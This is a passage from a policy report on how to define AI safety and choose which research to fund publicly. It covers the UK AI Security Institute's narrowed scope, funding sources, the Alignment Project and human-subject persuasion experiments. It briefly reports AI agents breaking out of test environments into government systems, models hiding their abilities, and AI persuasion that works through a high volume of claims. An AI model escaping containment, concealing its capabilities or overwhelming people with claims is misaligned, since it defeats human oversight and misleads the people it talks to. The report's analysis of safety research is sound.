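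The review supports the engineering definition well and the all-harms one much less. Its search terms did not include "fairness", "bias" or "discrimination", so it cannot show how much research exists on those subjects. "Robust" is also a common word in statistics, which probably helps explain why noise and outliers came first. The method also underrepresents work that fits the severe-risk definition. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out most preprints, company research and online forums, where much of the discussion of advanced AI takes place. The review shows funders that a large body of ordinary reliability research exists, but other search terms would have changed each topic's share of the results.

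### Lazar and Nelson's objection

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, objected to the field's methods more than to its list of risks. They were writing in *Science* as the UK was putting £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. They noted that companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They called the prevailing technical agenda "inadequate" and argued that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI.

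The Ada Lovelace Institute gave a practical reason for this view in *Safety first?* (2024). Those who test a new drug or aircraft engine know roughly how people will use it, but those who test a general-purpose model do not, and developers can change the model again before releasing it to the public. A good laboratory result is therefore weak evidence about the safety of an app that another company builds on the same model.

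This is a convincing case for adding sociotechnical research, but the word "only" is too strong. If a developer removes instructions for making a nerve agent from the training data, the risk may fall without anyone studying an institution. A funder could also accept the objection and keep a narrow list of risks. A body that worked only on biological weapons could still study how laboratories screen DNA orders and how their staff use chatbots.

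The two research communities have tried to find common ground. In November 2023, Lazar co-organised a workshop that brought safety researchers together with specialists in fairness, accountability and transparency (Stanford HAI, 2024). The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds considerable overlap in what the two communities want from AI. But Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) was still making Lazar and Nelson's case to policymakers. It cites the UK government's founding paper for the institute, which called for "sociotechnical infrastructure" to understand the risks.

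### The case for a narrow definition

Supporters of a narrow definition can argue that it keeps a public institute focused. The institute hires from a small pool of specialists and has to keep up with models that change every few months. If its mandate covers all harm from AI, every minister, charity and regulator worried about AI can claim its staff's time. A narrow mandate lets the director refuse these requests. It also builds expertise, since a team that tests twenty models in a row for skill at hacking will notice things that a team moving between hiring software and viruses will miss. Some harms are also harder to remedy than others. A court can partly compensate the victim of a biased hiring tool, but a government that fails to notice that a model can help create a pandemic virus may be unable to correct its mistake.

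Supporters of a broad definition reply that expertise comes from stable teams, and that a broad institute can have a team that works only on hacking. Separate institutes may also miss methods they could share. For example, Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on abusive language to follow the latest work on how models function internally. The point about refusals is harder to answer, because a director with a broad mandate does have fewer grounds for saying no.

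The definition of safety can also affect the institute's access to information and models. Some tests require secret knowledge, and developers hand over unreleased models voluntarily, so the institute needs the trust of security agencies and companies. Kyle (2025) stressed both relationships in a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*. Researchers on discrimination usually want to publish their findings and consult the people affected, which is difficult where much of the work is classified. A company might also hesitate to share an unreleased model with a team that could publicly call the model racist.

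But a narrow scope does not guarantee access. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give the UK's institute the early access it had asked for. Bias was still in the UK institute's official scope then, so the episode does not show how companies treat a narrower body. The Ada Lovelace Institute blamed the voluntary system and wanted a law to compel access. In November 2026, long after the scope had narrowed, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still warned in *Guardrails for growth* that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release. Secrecy is a reason to separate the teams that handle classified material from those that do not, but a government can do that within one programme.

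A body with a narrow remit may also be more likely to survive a change of government, which matters because building a good team takes years. Parties that disagree about discrimination usually agree that terrorists should not have biological weapons. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* observed that, for some people, "safety" had grown to include emotional harm, which it called a highly partisan issue. It noted that the UK institute's new focus was on harms with a clear perpetrator. Andy Burnham's government kept the institute after taking office in July 2026. In September, it gave the institute's new vice-chair, Jade Leung, a second role as security adviser to the government's AI taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). A large budget increase for the institute followed in October.

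The British record is weaker evidence than it looks. The institute had already survived a change of party, from Conservative to Labour in 2024, while its published scope still included bias. The 2026 change replaced one Labour prime minister with another. The extra money also came after months of security incidents, and just after governments and companies had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in a common programming language, as The Straits Times reported. Alarm about hacking alone could explain the increase. The American case fits the argument better, since an administration that complained of censorship kept its institute in a narrower form. But nobody knows whether it would have closed a broader one.

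Discrimination and privacy already have laws and regulators. Mary-Ann Stephenson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the Equality and Human Rights Commission has a wide remit under the Equality Act and the Human Rights Act. The data protection regulator told the same committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) counts at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI. No regulator has long experience of models that evade human control, so a new institute can add more on that problem than on discrimination or privacy.

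The committee heard this evidence and disagreed. It found the law "patchy and confused", with no single body to coordinate the regulators, and according to Mondaq it concluded that regulators have no power to test AI systems before release. Regulators also enforce rules more than they do basic research. Before the equality regulator can act against a discriminatory model, someone has to find out that it discriminates, and how. This is a strong argument for funding bias research, but a weaker one for putting that research in a security institute.

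### The British dispute over bias

The scope of AI safety became a public argument in February 2025, when the UK government said that its renamed AI Security Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Officials defended the decision partly by saying that nothing had changed. A spokesperson told UKTN, a technology news site, that these subjects had "never been priorities for the Institute". That is hard to reconcile with a promise by Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded it. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he had said that the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme.

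The other defence, which Kyle gave in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, was that the staff were scientists and should not act as politicians, so it was not their job to rule on what is biased. This is partly right, because experts disagree about what fairness requires, and a government scientist who declares a model unfair has taken a side. But scientists can measure how often a model makes mistakes about women and about men, and leave ministers to decide what difference is acceptable.

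The same division of labour applies to severe risks. How much help with chemistry a public chatbot may give is also a political decision. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the lack of definitions of acceptable harm first among ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, and said that such decisions must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. If the need for political judgement ruled out research on bias, it would also rule out research on weapons.

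The critics objected to different things. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that a range of harms might now go unaddressed, that it was unclear who would deal with them, and that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, was more concerned about transparency. He said that if the government lost interest in the data that companies use to train models, it would leave decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms. *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (Khlaaf, 2025), written for an American research institute, did not mention bias. Khlaaf feared that military AI systems would be declared safe after superficial checks "under the banner of security", and she wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships.

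By late 2026 Birtwistle's question about who would deal with bias still had no good answer. The grant scheme that Kyle named had finished, the department responsible for AI assurance no longer existed, and the human rights committee was calling for a new law and a new regulator. Birtwistle's prediction about public opinion is harder to confirm. In November the business committee wrote that recent incidents had damaged trust in AI, citing agents that had broken out of test environments and entered government systems. Those are security failures, and they make the government's priorities look better than they did in 2025. Khlaaf's concern also still applied, because the institute continued to rely on the companies' goodwill. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

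Putting bias back into the institute's scope would not have addressed all of the critics' concerns. The human rights committee heard about AI systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and others that flag workers for disciplinary action without good cause. Many of these systems are probably simple, specialised programs that an institute for frontier AI would have little reason to test.

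### A model that gives one group worse medical advice

A hypothetical general-purpose chatbot, widely used, answers questions about symptoms. When users need to go to hospital at once, it tells 96 per cent of those who write in fluent English to go, and 84 per cent of those who write in the English of a recent learner. The two groups ask equally often, so the overall figure is 90 per cent. If learners ask 500,000 questions a year that call for this advice, the 12-point gap means 60,000 more missed warnings than if the chatbot served them as well as fluent speakers.

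Under the severe-risk definition, the case depends on how the mandate measures severity. Each mistake affects one patient, so a body that looks for single disasters would leave it out, while one that adds up a year's injuries might include it. Bengio and colleagues' categories cover the chatbot's wrong answers, as a reliability problem, but not its bias, which is one of the subjects they dropped in 2026. A researcher could study why the chatbot misses 10 per cent of emergencies and would almost certainly discover the gap between the groups, but it is less clear whether the researcher's team could then spend a year closing it.

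The all-harms definition clearly covers this case. The project would still have to compete with every other project for funding, and its team would need doctors and patients as well as programmers. The definition would probably still exclude research on how an injured patient could get compensation.

For an engineer, whether the chatbot has failed depends on the requirement. If it has to be right 90 per cent of the time overall, it passes and there is no failure to study, but it fails if it has to reach 90 per cent for each group. Somebody must decide which groups to compare and how large a gap to allow, which is the kind of judgement Kyle did not want scientists to make. The cause also matters. If the chatbot saw too little learners' English in training, this is a standard robustness problem, like many in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review. But if the training data came from hospitals where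 doctors had been slower to treat these patients as emergencies, the chatbot would be copying its data accurately, and an engineer who checked its answers against the hospital records would find nothing wrong.

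## Choosing the technical topics that need public money

Any definition of AI safety will include more technical topics than a funder's budget can cover. Four questions help funders choose among them: how important a topic is, how tractable it is, how much public money would add, and whether a public body is better placed than others to do the work. Funders have to estimate the answers, and a wrong estimate of any of them can lead to a poor choice.

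### The four tests

Importance is the amount of harm the research would prevent if it succeeded and people used the results. A funder can estimate it from the size of the harm and the share the research could remove, or ask experts to rate it. The usual mistake is to rate how serious the danger is instead of how much harm the research would prevent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, discusses a case where the two differ, AI-generated sexual abuse images of children. The harm is grave, but the science is comparatively mature, and the main obstacle is that companies have not adopted common standards and durable safeguards. A rule requiring them to do so may therefore do more good than another research grant.

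Tractability is the progress that a given sum would buy in a given time. Researchers in the area can estimate it, and funders can check their estimates against the results of earlier grants. Tractability depends heavily on the sum, since a secure laboratory may be impossible to build for £5 million but routine for £50 million. Ratings also tend to be higher for topics where progress is easy to count, such as new benchmarks, than for those where a good year's work might end with a better understanding of why an approach fails.

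Additionality is the share of the funded research that would not have happened without the public money. The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund gives grants of up to £200,000 for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the Institute's *Grants* page. Every applicant has a reason to claim this, and reviewers can rarely check. Funders can get better evidence by following up the applicants who narrowly missed out. If most found money elsewhere and did the work anyway, the winners probably would have too. But this takes a year or two, so it can't help with the first round of grants.

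A public body may have an advantage because it has classified knowledge, is independent of the companies, or can wait longer for results. A funder can estimate this advantage by asking what a government team could do that a university with the same money could not. Officials may well overestimate it. Weapons evaluations need classified knowledge, but most alignment research doesn't. A government team is still answerable to ministers, and it can wait for results only while its funding lasts.

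### A scoring example

Suppose a funder rates importance out of 10, estimates tractability and additionality as fractions, and multiplies the three. Topic A is training chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. It gets 9 for importance and 0.5 for tractability, but only 0.2 for additionality because companies already pay for such work. Its score is 9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. Topic B is finding ways for outsiders to audit a model without the developer's help. It gets 6, 0.5 and 0.8, for a score of 2.4. The funder picks B, although A is more important. (All these numbers are invented.)

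The result depends mostly on additionality, which is probably the number the funder knows least about. If companies research A but keep the results to themselves, little work on it would be published without public money, and its additionality might be 0.6. A would then score 2.7 and beat B. The two topics tie when A's additionality is about 0.53. The guess about B could also be wrong. If a foundation is planning a large programme on B, B's additionality might be only 0.2, which would reduce its score to 0.6 and put it behind A.

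Ranges are safer than single estimates. If A's additionality lies between 0.1 and 0.6 and B's between 0.3 and 0.9, A scores between 0.45 and 2.7, and B between 0.9 and 2.7. B still looks better, but spending a few weeks asking other funders about their plans would improve the decision more than another expert panel on importance.

Importance scores out of 10 can hide how much more one topic matters than another. A 9 is one and a half times a 6, but A's 9 might stand for research that would save 10,000 lives and B's 6 for research that would save 100. After multiplying by the same fractions, A would save 1,000 lives and B 40. Multiplication makes sense only if the numbers measure real quantities, so a rough estimate of lives or money is better than a score out of 10.

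The score leaves out public advantage, which matters more for deciding who should do the research than whether it is worth doing. A topic that scores well but needs no secrets, special independence or unusual patience is a good candidate for a university grant.

### What 53 experts recommended

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of importance and tractability for 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025.

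Respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving an area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. The first six areas below ranked highest, and the last two scored well only on importance.

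| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Ratings per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3–4 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
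| Cyber evaluations | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
| Confidential computing and isolated environments | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 |
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |

Most of the top-ranked areas involve measuring or monitoring AI systems, while the traditional theory of machine learning ranked near the bottom. But the exact order means very little, because only three people rated the importance of the top area. All three strongly agreed that it was important, and if one had merely agreed, it would have fallen to third place. The result for hidden abilities is more reliable because it is based on 16 ratings. O'Brien and colleagues also left 29 areas out of the ranking because too few people had rated them, so a topic's absence isn't evidence against it.

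For their survey, O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers who had written leading papers in each area, and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew well. A researcher who has spent years on a problem probably thinks it is important, and gains if a funder agrees. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues treat this as a strong signal for funders, but it is also what one would expect from people rating their own subjects. Outsiders, though, could hardly judge what $10 million would achieve in a field they don't know. A funder repeating the survey could ask each expert to compare their own area with a neighbouring one, which would make it harder to rate everything highly.

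O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left sociotechnical research out of their survey, and only one respondent reported working mainly for a government. An agency therefore can't use their ranking to choose between funding tests of hacking and studies of employment. The ranking includes persuasion, but only as a capability to test for in models.

The survey also did not measure whether public money would support work that would not otherwise happen. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that evaluations of dangerous capabilities are underfunded, partly because five of the 31 respondents who favoured this kind of work named lack of money for top talent as the main bottleneck. This is weak evidence, and other funders are active in these areas. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropies set up in late 2023 with over $10 million, has paid for cyber evaluations of agents and a study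 of human uplift, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The case for public money is stronger for research on hidden abilities, because a developer may benefit from understating what its model can do, for instance to satisfy a regulator, and so has less reason to look for them.

Two respondents raised concerns that bear on whether a government should fund the work at all. One worried that research on forecasting new abilities could help companies build more capable models, which would offset the gain in safety. The other said that tools for monitoring agents overlap with ordinary surveillance, so funders should favour monitoring outside direct government control. A ministry that scores this topic highly might therefore do better to pay a university to develop the tools.

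### The Singapore Consensus as a map

Funders can check a list of topics for gaps against the two editions of the Singapore Consensus. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It divided technical research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The 2026 edition added societal resilience because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough.

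The topics within each area are quite specific. Risk assessment includes evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. Development includes keeping weapons-related material out of training data, and control includes monitoring an agent and intervening while it runs. Resilience covers repairing software flaws faster and screening commercial DNA orders.

The process favoured topics that already had supporters. The organisers of the 2025 edition drew on existing agendas, including those of the UK institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and looked for points of broad agreement. A promising idea that divided the experts, or that nobody had yet put in an agenda, was less likely to be included. O'Brien and colleagues note that the 2025 edition did not rank its topics. Casper and colleagues identify urgent directions in the new edition, but a topic's urgency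 does not show that public money would fund work that would not happen otherwise. A topic that every major agenda includes may already have the most money.

The 2026 edition also covers little social research. It recommends real-world trials of how AI affects mental health, with gradual release as for a medicine, and the persuasion researchers could work on these. But its priorities for "AI agents in the economy" are about keeping agents reliable and secure, and none addresses how agents affect employment. Casper and colleagues describe the document as a consensus on technical priorities, so the omission is reasonable, but a ministry that copied it as its whole programme would leave out the labour economists without having decided to.

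### Who already pays for safety research

The newest count of published work, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, covers 55,794 papers that three large machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. A language model classified each paper from its title and abstract. The share about safety rose from 0.3 per cent (9 papers) in 2019 to 8.3 per cent (999 papers) in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which also covers specialist ethics conferences, found an increase from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. The two counts differ by only 0.3 percentage points for 2025, so the growth is probably real.

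AI safety research is spread very unevenly across topics. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found 657 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, but only 9 on controlling untrustworthy models and 3 on biological risks. Some work on biological risks is secret, and many safety researchers publish reports or preprints without submitting them to a conference, so a funder should not conclude that hardly anyone works on the subject. The growth in safety research hasn't helped every neighbouring subject. *Whose Safety?* found only 30 papers focused on race among 3,307 on safety or ethics at the four main machine-learning conferences.

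In the same count, 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with full text available had a link to a listed dedicated safety organisation or funder. Most of the others probably came from researchers with ordinary university or company funding. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that public and non-profit bodies were the main supporters of AI research at top conferences, while 9 per cent of papers in 2022 acknowledged industry funding. Counting acknowledgements leaves out the salaries of company researchers, so it understates what companies spend. A new government programme may partly pay for work that the government's research councils would have funded anyway.

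| Source of money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | $108 million, plus $52 million with conditions | One non-profit working on alignment |
| UK government, 2025/26 | £66 million | Running the AI Security Institute |
| Alignment Project, first round | Over £27 million | Grants to about 60 alignment projects |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | $40 million planned | Grants in 21 areas of technical safety |
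| Open Philanthropy, by 2025 | $25 million | Benchmarks for AI agents |
| AI Safety Fund, since 2023 | Over $10 million | Outside research, much of it evaluations |

These sums cannot be added up to a world total because they cover different periods and leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Figures for other countries can be even harder to find. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reported that Chinese researchers published 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, but found no figures for how much money reaches independent researchers.

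Three of the six lines in the table belong to one foundation, because Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving. It appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, compared with 10 for the next most common philanthropic funder. A government could learn a lot about additionality by calling the foundation before each funding round. Dependence on a single donor is also an argument for public money, because a change in the donor's priorities could leave a whole topic unfunded.

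Private funders also publish their plans. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* lists a 2026 call from the charity Schmidt Sciences for interpretability research, with grants of $300,000 to $1 million. Given the number of papers and the private interest, interpretability probably has lower additionality than a subject like control. According to IT-Online's *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (2026), government research budgets across the OECD fell by 2.7 per cent in real terms in 2025, while software and computer services firms among the largest corporate investors increased theirs by 23 per cent in the first half of 2026. As public budgets shrink, it becomes more wasteful to fund work the companies would have done anyway.

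### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a grant programme, in July 2025 with over £15 million. Further contributions had brought the fund to more than £27 million by February 2026, when the Institute announced the first 60 projects, in eight countries. The Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The Institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and then sent full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. The average grant works out at about £450,000.

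The programme funds work on a narrow list of risks from a wide range of disciplines. An eligible project must help either to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, or to design systems that do not attempt them. The Institute's *Our priority research areas* turns these two aims into questions for each discipline, so that specialists can start from problems they recognise. The disciplines include machine learning, cognitive science, economics, game theory, cryptography and computational complexity (the study of how much computation a problem requires).

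This programme includes economics, but not labour economics. In one project, Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are using the theory of incentives and information to study how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users over time, and whether letting it remember or forget things could make it safer. In another, physicists and computer scientists at Stanford aim to make the results of training easier to predict. A programme can therefore draw on many disciplines without studying AI's effects on society.

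The Institute assessed the initial applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability. These criteria did not include additionality, or whether the work would happen only with the grant, although the Institute asks about it in its own Challenge Fund. The 41 shortlisted applicants who received nothing would make a good comparison group. If the Institute asked them in 2027 how much of the proposed work they had done anyway, it would have a better estimate of additionality than any reviewer could have given in advance.

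The second round did not open when it was due, so it has not changed the programme. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026), the UK government promised a new round that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute said on its page for *The Alignment Project*, without giving a reason, that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

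In the meantime, members of the team that ran the programme had left to start a non-profit called Resolution. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* names Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, among the founders. In July, Resolution received a private grant from Coefficient Giving (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). If Resolution meets all the conditions, the grant will be more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's first round. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it the foundation's largest technical safety grant so far, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

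A funder who estimated the additionality of alignment research at 0.8 in the spring would have needed to reconsider by the autumn. The new money probably makes a public grant less necessary for the theoretical work that Resolution plans to do. It also increases competition for the few people who can do that work, so public money may buy less of their time. The estimate could stay high for topics that Resolution neglects, which might include some of the economics and cognitive science. The episode also counts against the idea that governments are patient funders, since a public programme missed its second round while a foundation made its largest commitment to the field.

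### The risk from company money

The Alignment Project's backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and enough to fund 12 projects at the average grant size. It said that the contribution would not influence the selection process (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*) and that outside teams could explore ideas that did not fit any one company's plans. The Institute runs the selection, so a company has no obvious way to veto a project it dislikes.

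Company money can affect which topics get funded even if companies play no part in judging applications. AI developers need alignment research for their own products and are happy to help pay for it. They would probably be less keen to co-fund a study of whether their chatbots make users dependent. If a ministry habitually starts programmes that attract partners, it will fund more of the topics companies like, even if every individual selection is fair. The form of the contribution also affects which research it can support. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation and one of the backers, listed up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. Credits are very useful for large experiments on models, but they do almost nothing for a mathematician who needs a postdoc.

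Some evidence suggests that company funding is linked to a different kind of research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* found that such papers were more insular and relied more on recent work. But companies may choose researchers who already work that way, and a shared fund under a public body differs from a direct company grant. The breadth of the first 60 projects is some evidence against strong company influence, although outsiders cannot compare them with the rejected proposals.

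Personal ties may be as large a risk. Yoshua Bengio sits on the expert board that advises on the programme's direction, and LawZero, a non-profit he founded, received one of the grants. He may have had no part in that decision, since separate reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals. In a field this small, banning all such ties would exclude many of the best applicants. A funder can instead publish who withdrew from which decisions, and how many proposals it received and funded on each topic. It can also require companies' contributions to go into the common pool without conditions. Partners in such a fund can attach conditions if the organiser agrees, as Canada did when it reserved its contribution of up to $1 million for Canadian research.

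### Paying for safe places to test

Experts rate cyber evaluations highly as a research topic, but the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and reached real systems add to their cost. To measure how well a model attacks computers, a team has to give it tools and some freedom to act. If the test environment fails to contain the model, people outside the research can be harmed. A grant for cyber evaluations should therefore cover the cost of isolation. Funding this work at ten universities also creates ten places where isolation could fail.

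A shared facility may be cheaper and safer than separate ones. With invented numbers, if proper isolation costs £4 million per site, ten sites cost £40 million, while one facility with room for all ten teams might cost £15 million and have full-time security staff. But a serious failure there would stop all ten projects at once. Teams might also have to queue, and delays matter when models change every few months.

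O'Brien's respondents rated the importance of test infrastructure, including isolated environments and access control, highly even before the 2026 incidents. They rated its tractability lower, but on the basis of $10 million in funding over two years. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for this kind of work, which suits a public body with a stable budget.

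Whether public money funds work that would not happen otherwise depends on whose tests it supports. After the incidents, AI companies have strong reasons to improve their own test environments, and a government could require them to do so at their own expense. They have much less reason to build secure facilities for outside testers. Casper and colleagues include secure access for such testers among the measures needed to evaluate models that may hide their abilities. A government site could provide that access, and could also handle classified material in a separate part of the building.

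Much of the work would be engineering and maintenance. Casper and colleagues observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so a funder needs to pay people to install, check and repair safeguards rather than wait for a scientific breakthrough. A research panel that rewards novelty will probably rank proposals for this work below almost any proposal for a new benchmark, which is a good reason to judge them in a separate competition.

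## Research on how AI affects beliefs and behaviour

Tests at a secure site can reveal a model's capabilities, but some harms depend on how people respond to the model. O'Brien's respondents rated persuasion highly as a capability to test for. A team can test it without recruiting people by having one language model argue while another plays the listener. The result then depends on how well the second model imitates a person, which the team can check only by running the experiment with people.

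At least four safety questions need human subjects. Researchers want to know whether a model changes what people believe or do, whether it helps a novice do something dangerous, whether people notice its mistakes, and whether they come to depend on it. (Its effects on jobs also involve people, but economists mostly study those with records from firms.)

### What Irving and Askell proposed

Irving and Askell argued for bringing social scientists into the field in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), before chatbots became popular. They noted that developers train AI systems partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. People are biased, tire easily and lack expert knowledge, so a system trained this way can learn to give answers that sound right but are wrong.

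One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Debate works only if telling the truth is the best way to win, which depends on the judge. A good judge can follow an argument they could never have thought of, but a prejudiced judge will reward the debater who plays to the prejudice. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would improve judges' decisions above some level of ability and worsen them below it. They did not know whether most people were above or below that level, and could not find out by improving machine learning.

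Models in 2019 could not debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell suggested using people as the two debaters and the judge. They had tried a game in which the debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog and the judge did not. One debater lied about the animal, and at the end each could show the judge a single pixel. The honest debater usually won, but they distrusted the result because people find it hard to lie quickly and an AI system might not. In another trial, the judge misunderstood a computer science question and sided with the liar. Irving and Askell concluded that machine-learning researchers needed help from people trained to design experiments.

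Some of what OpenAI's paper *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) proposed has happened. In a post about the paper, the company announced that it would hire social scientists full time. Geoffrey Irving, who wrote the paper with Amanda Askell, later became chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, which now has a team running experiments on people. Once models could argue fluently, researchers had less need for debates between humans and moved on to AI debaters with human judges, as Irving and Askell had intended.

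The results for human judges are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges answered questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. Weaker AI models did not improve in the same way as judges, so a team that had used them in place of people would have reached the wrong conclusion. Irving and Askell had also asked whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another. The 2026 paper claims that the benefit of debate does carry over to related topics, but the rise there, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was far from statistically significant.

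*Confirmation bias* (2025) used a harder test than the debate study, which measured improvement on a person's first guess. It compared people who had help checking a strong model with people who simply consulted it, and across two studies the people with help did no better. According to the paper, there was no known published experiment in which a method of this kind had beaten simple consultation with a modern frontier model.

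"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists", by Irving and Askell, proposes research on people as judges of AI systems in training, which is a narrower programme than its title suggests. Most of the UK AI Security Institute's experiments instead study people as users of AI. The Institute's 2026 job advertisement for a *Research Assistant* lists the Human Influence team's topics as persuasion, deception, advice-giving, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and relationships between people and AI, but does not mention people's ability to supervise AI. A funder who wants both kinds of research should name both in the programme's scope.

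### AI against expert persuaders

Earlier experiments had found that AI could match ordinary people at changing minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether AI could beat skilled persuaders who had money at stake. The researchers, several of them from the Institute and the University of Oxford, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

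In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI model for about 14 minutes and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. The effects below are differences from the control group, in points on that scale.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay and preparation | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
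|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | £12, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | £30, about 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140, a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the participants except the online workers also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which showed them what the AI model would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. By one measure, the coaching cut AI's lead over the debaters from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the improvement in the debaters' own persuasiveness was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

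The AI models lost their lead when the researchers made them write as slowly and briefly as a human debater. Normally a model sent almost 300 words in under a second, and a conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. At human speed and length, it contained about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was false, which is some of the best evidence on whether people notice errors. The results suggest that limiting the length of replies is a possible safeguard, which a team scoring models without human participants could easily have missed.

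The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect from human persuaders, and they found no detectable effect on a new donation. Two points could still matter in a close election, but a campaign would have to get millions of voters to exchange messages for a quarter of an hour, which these participants were paid to do. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations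 would accumulate.

The experiments also left out some of the most effective human persuaders. Participants talked to strangers by text, and a friend or family doctor might be more persuasive than a debating champion. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to prevent the use of AI-written text, but this may have slowed people who normally work from prepared answers.

### Novices in a laboratory

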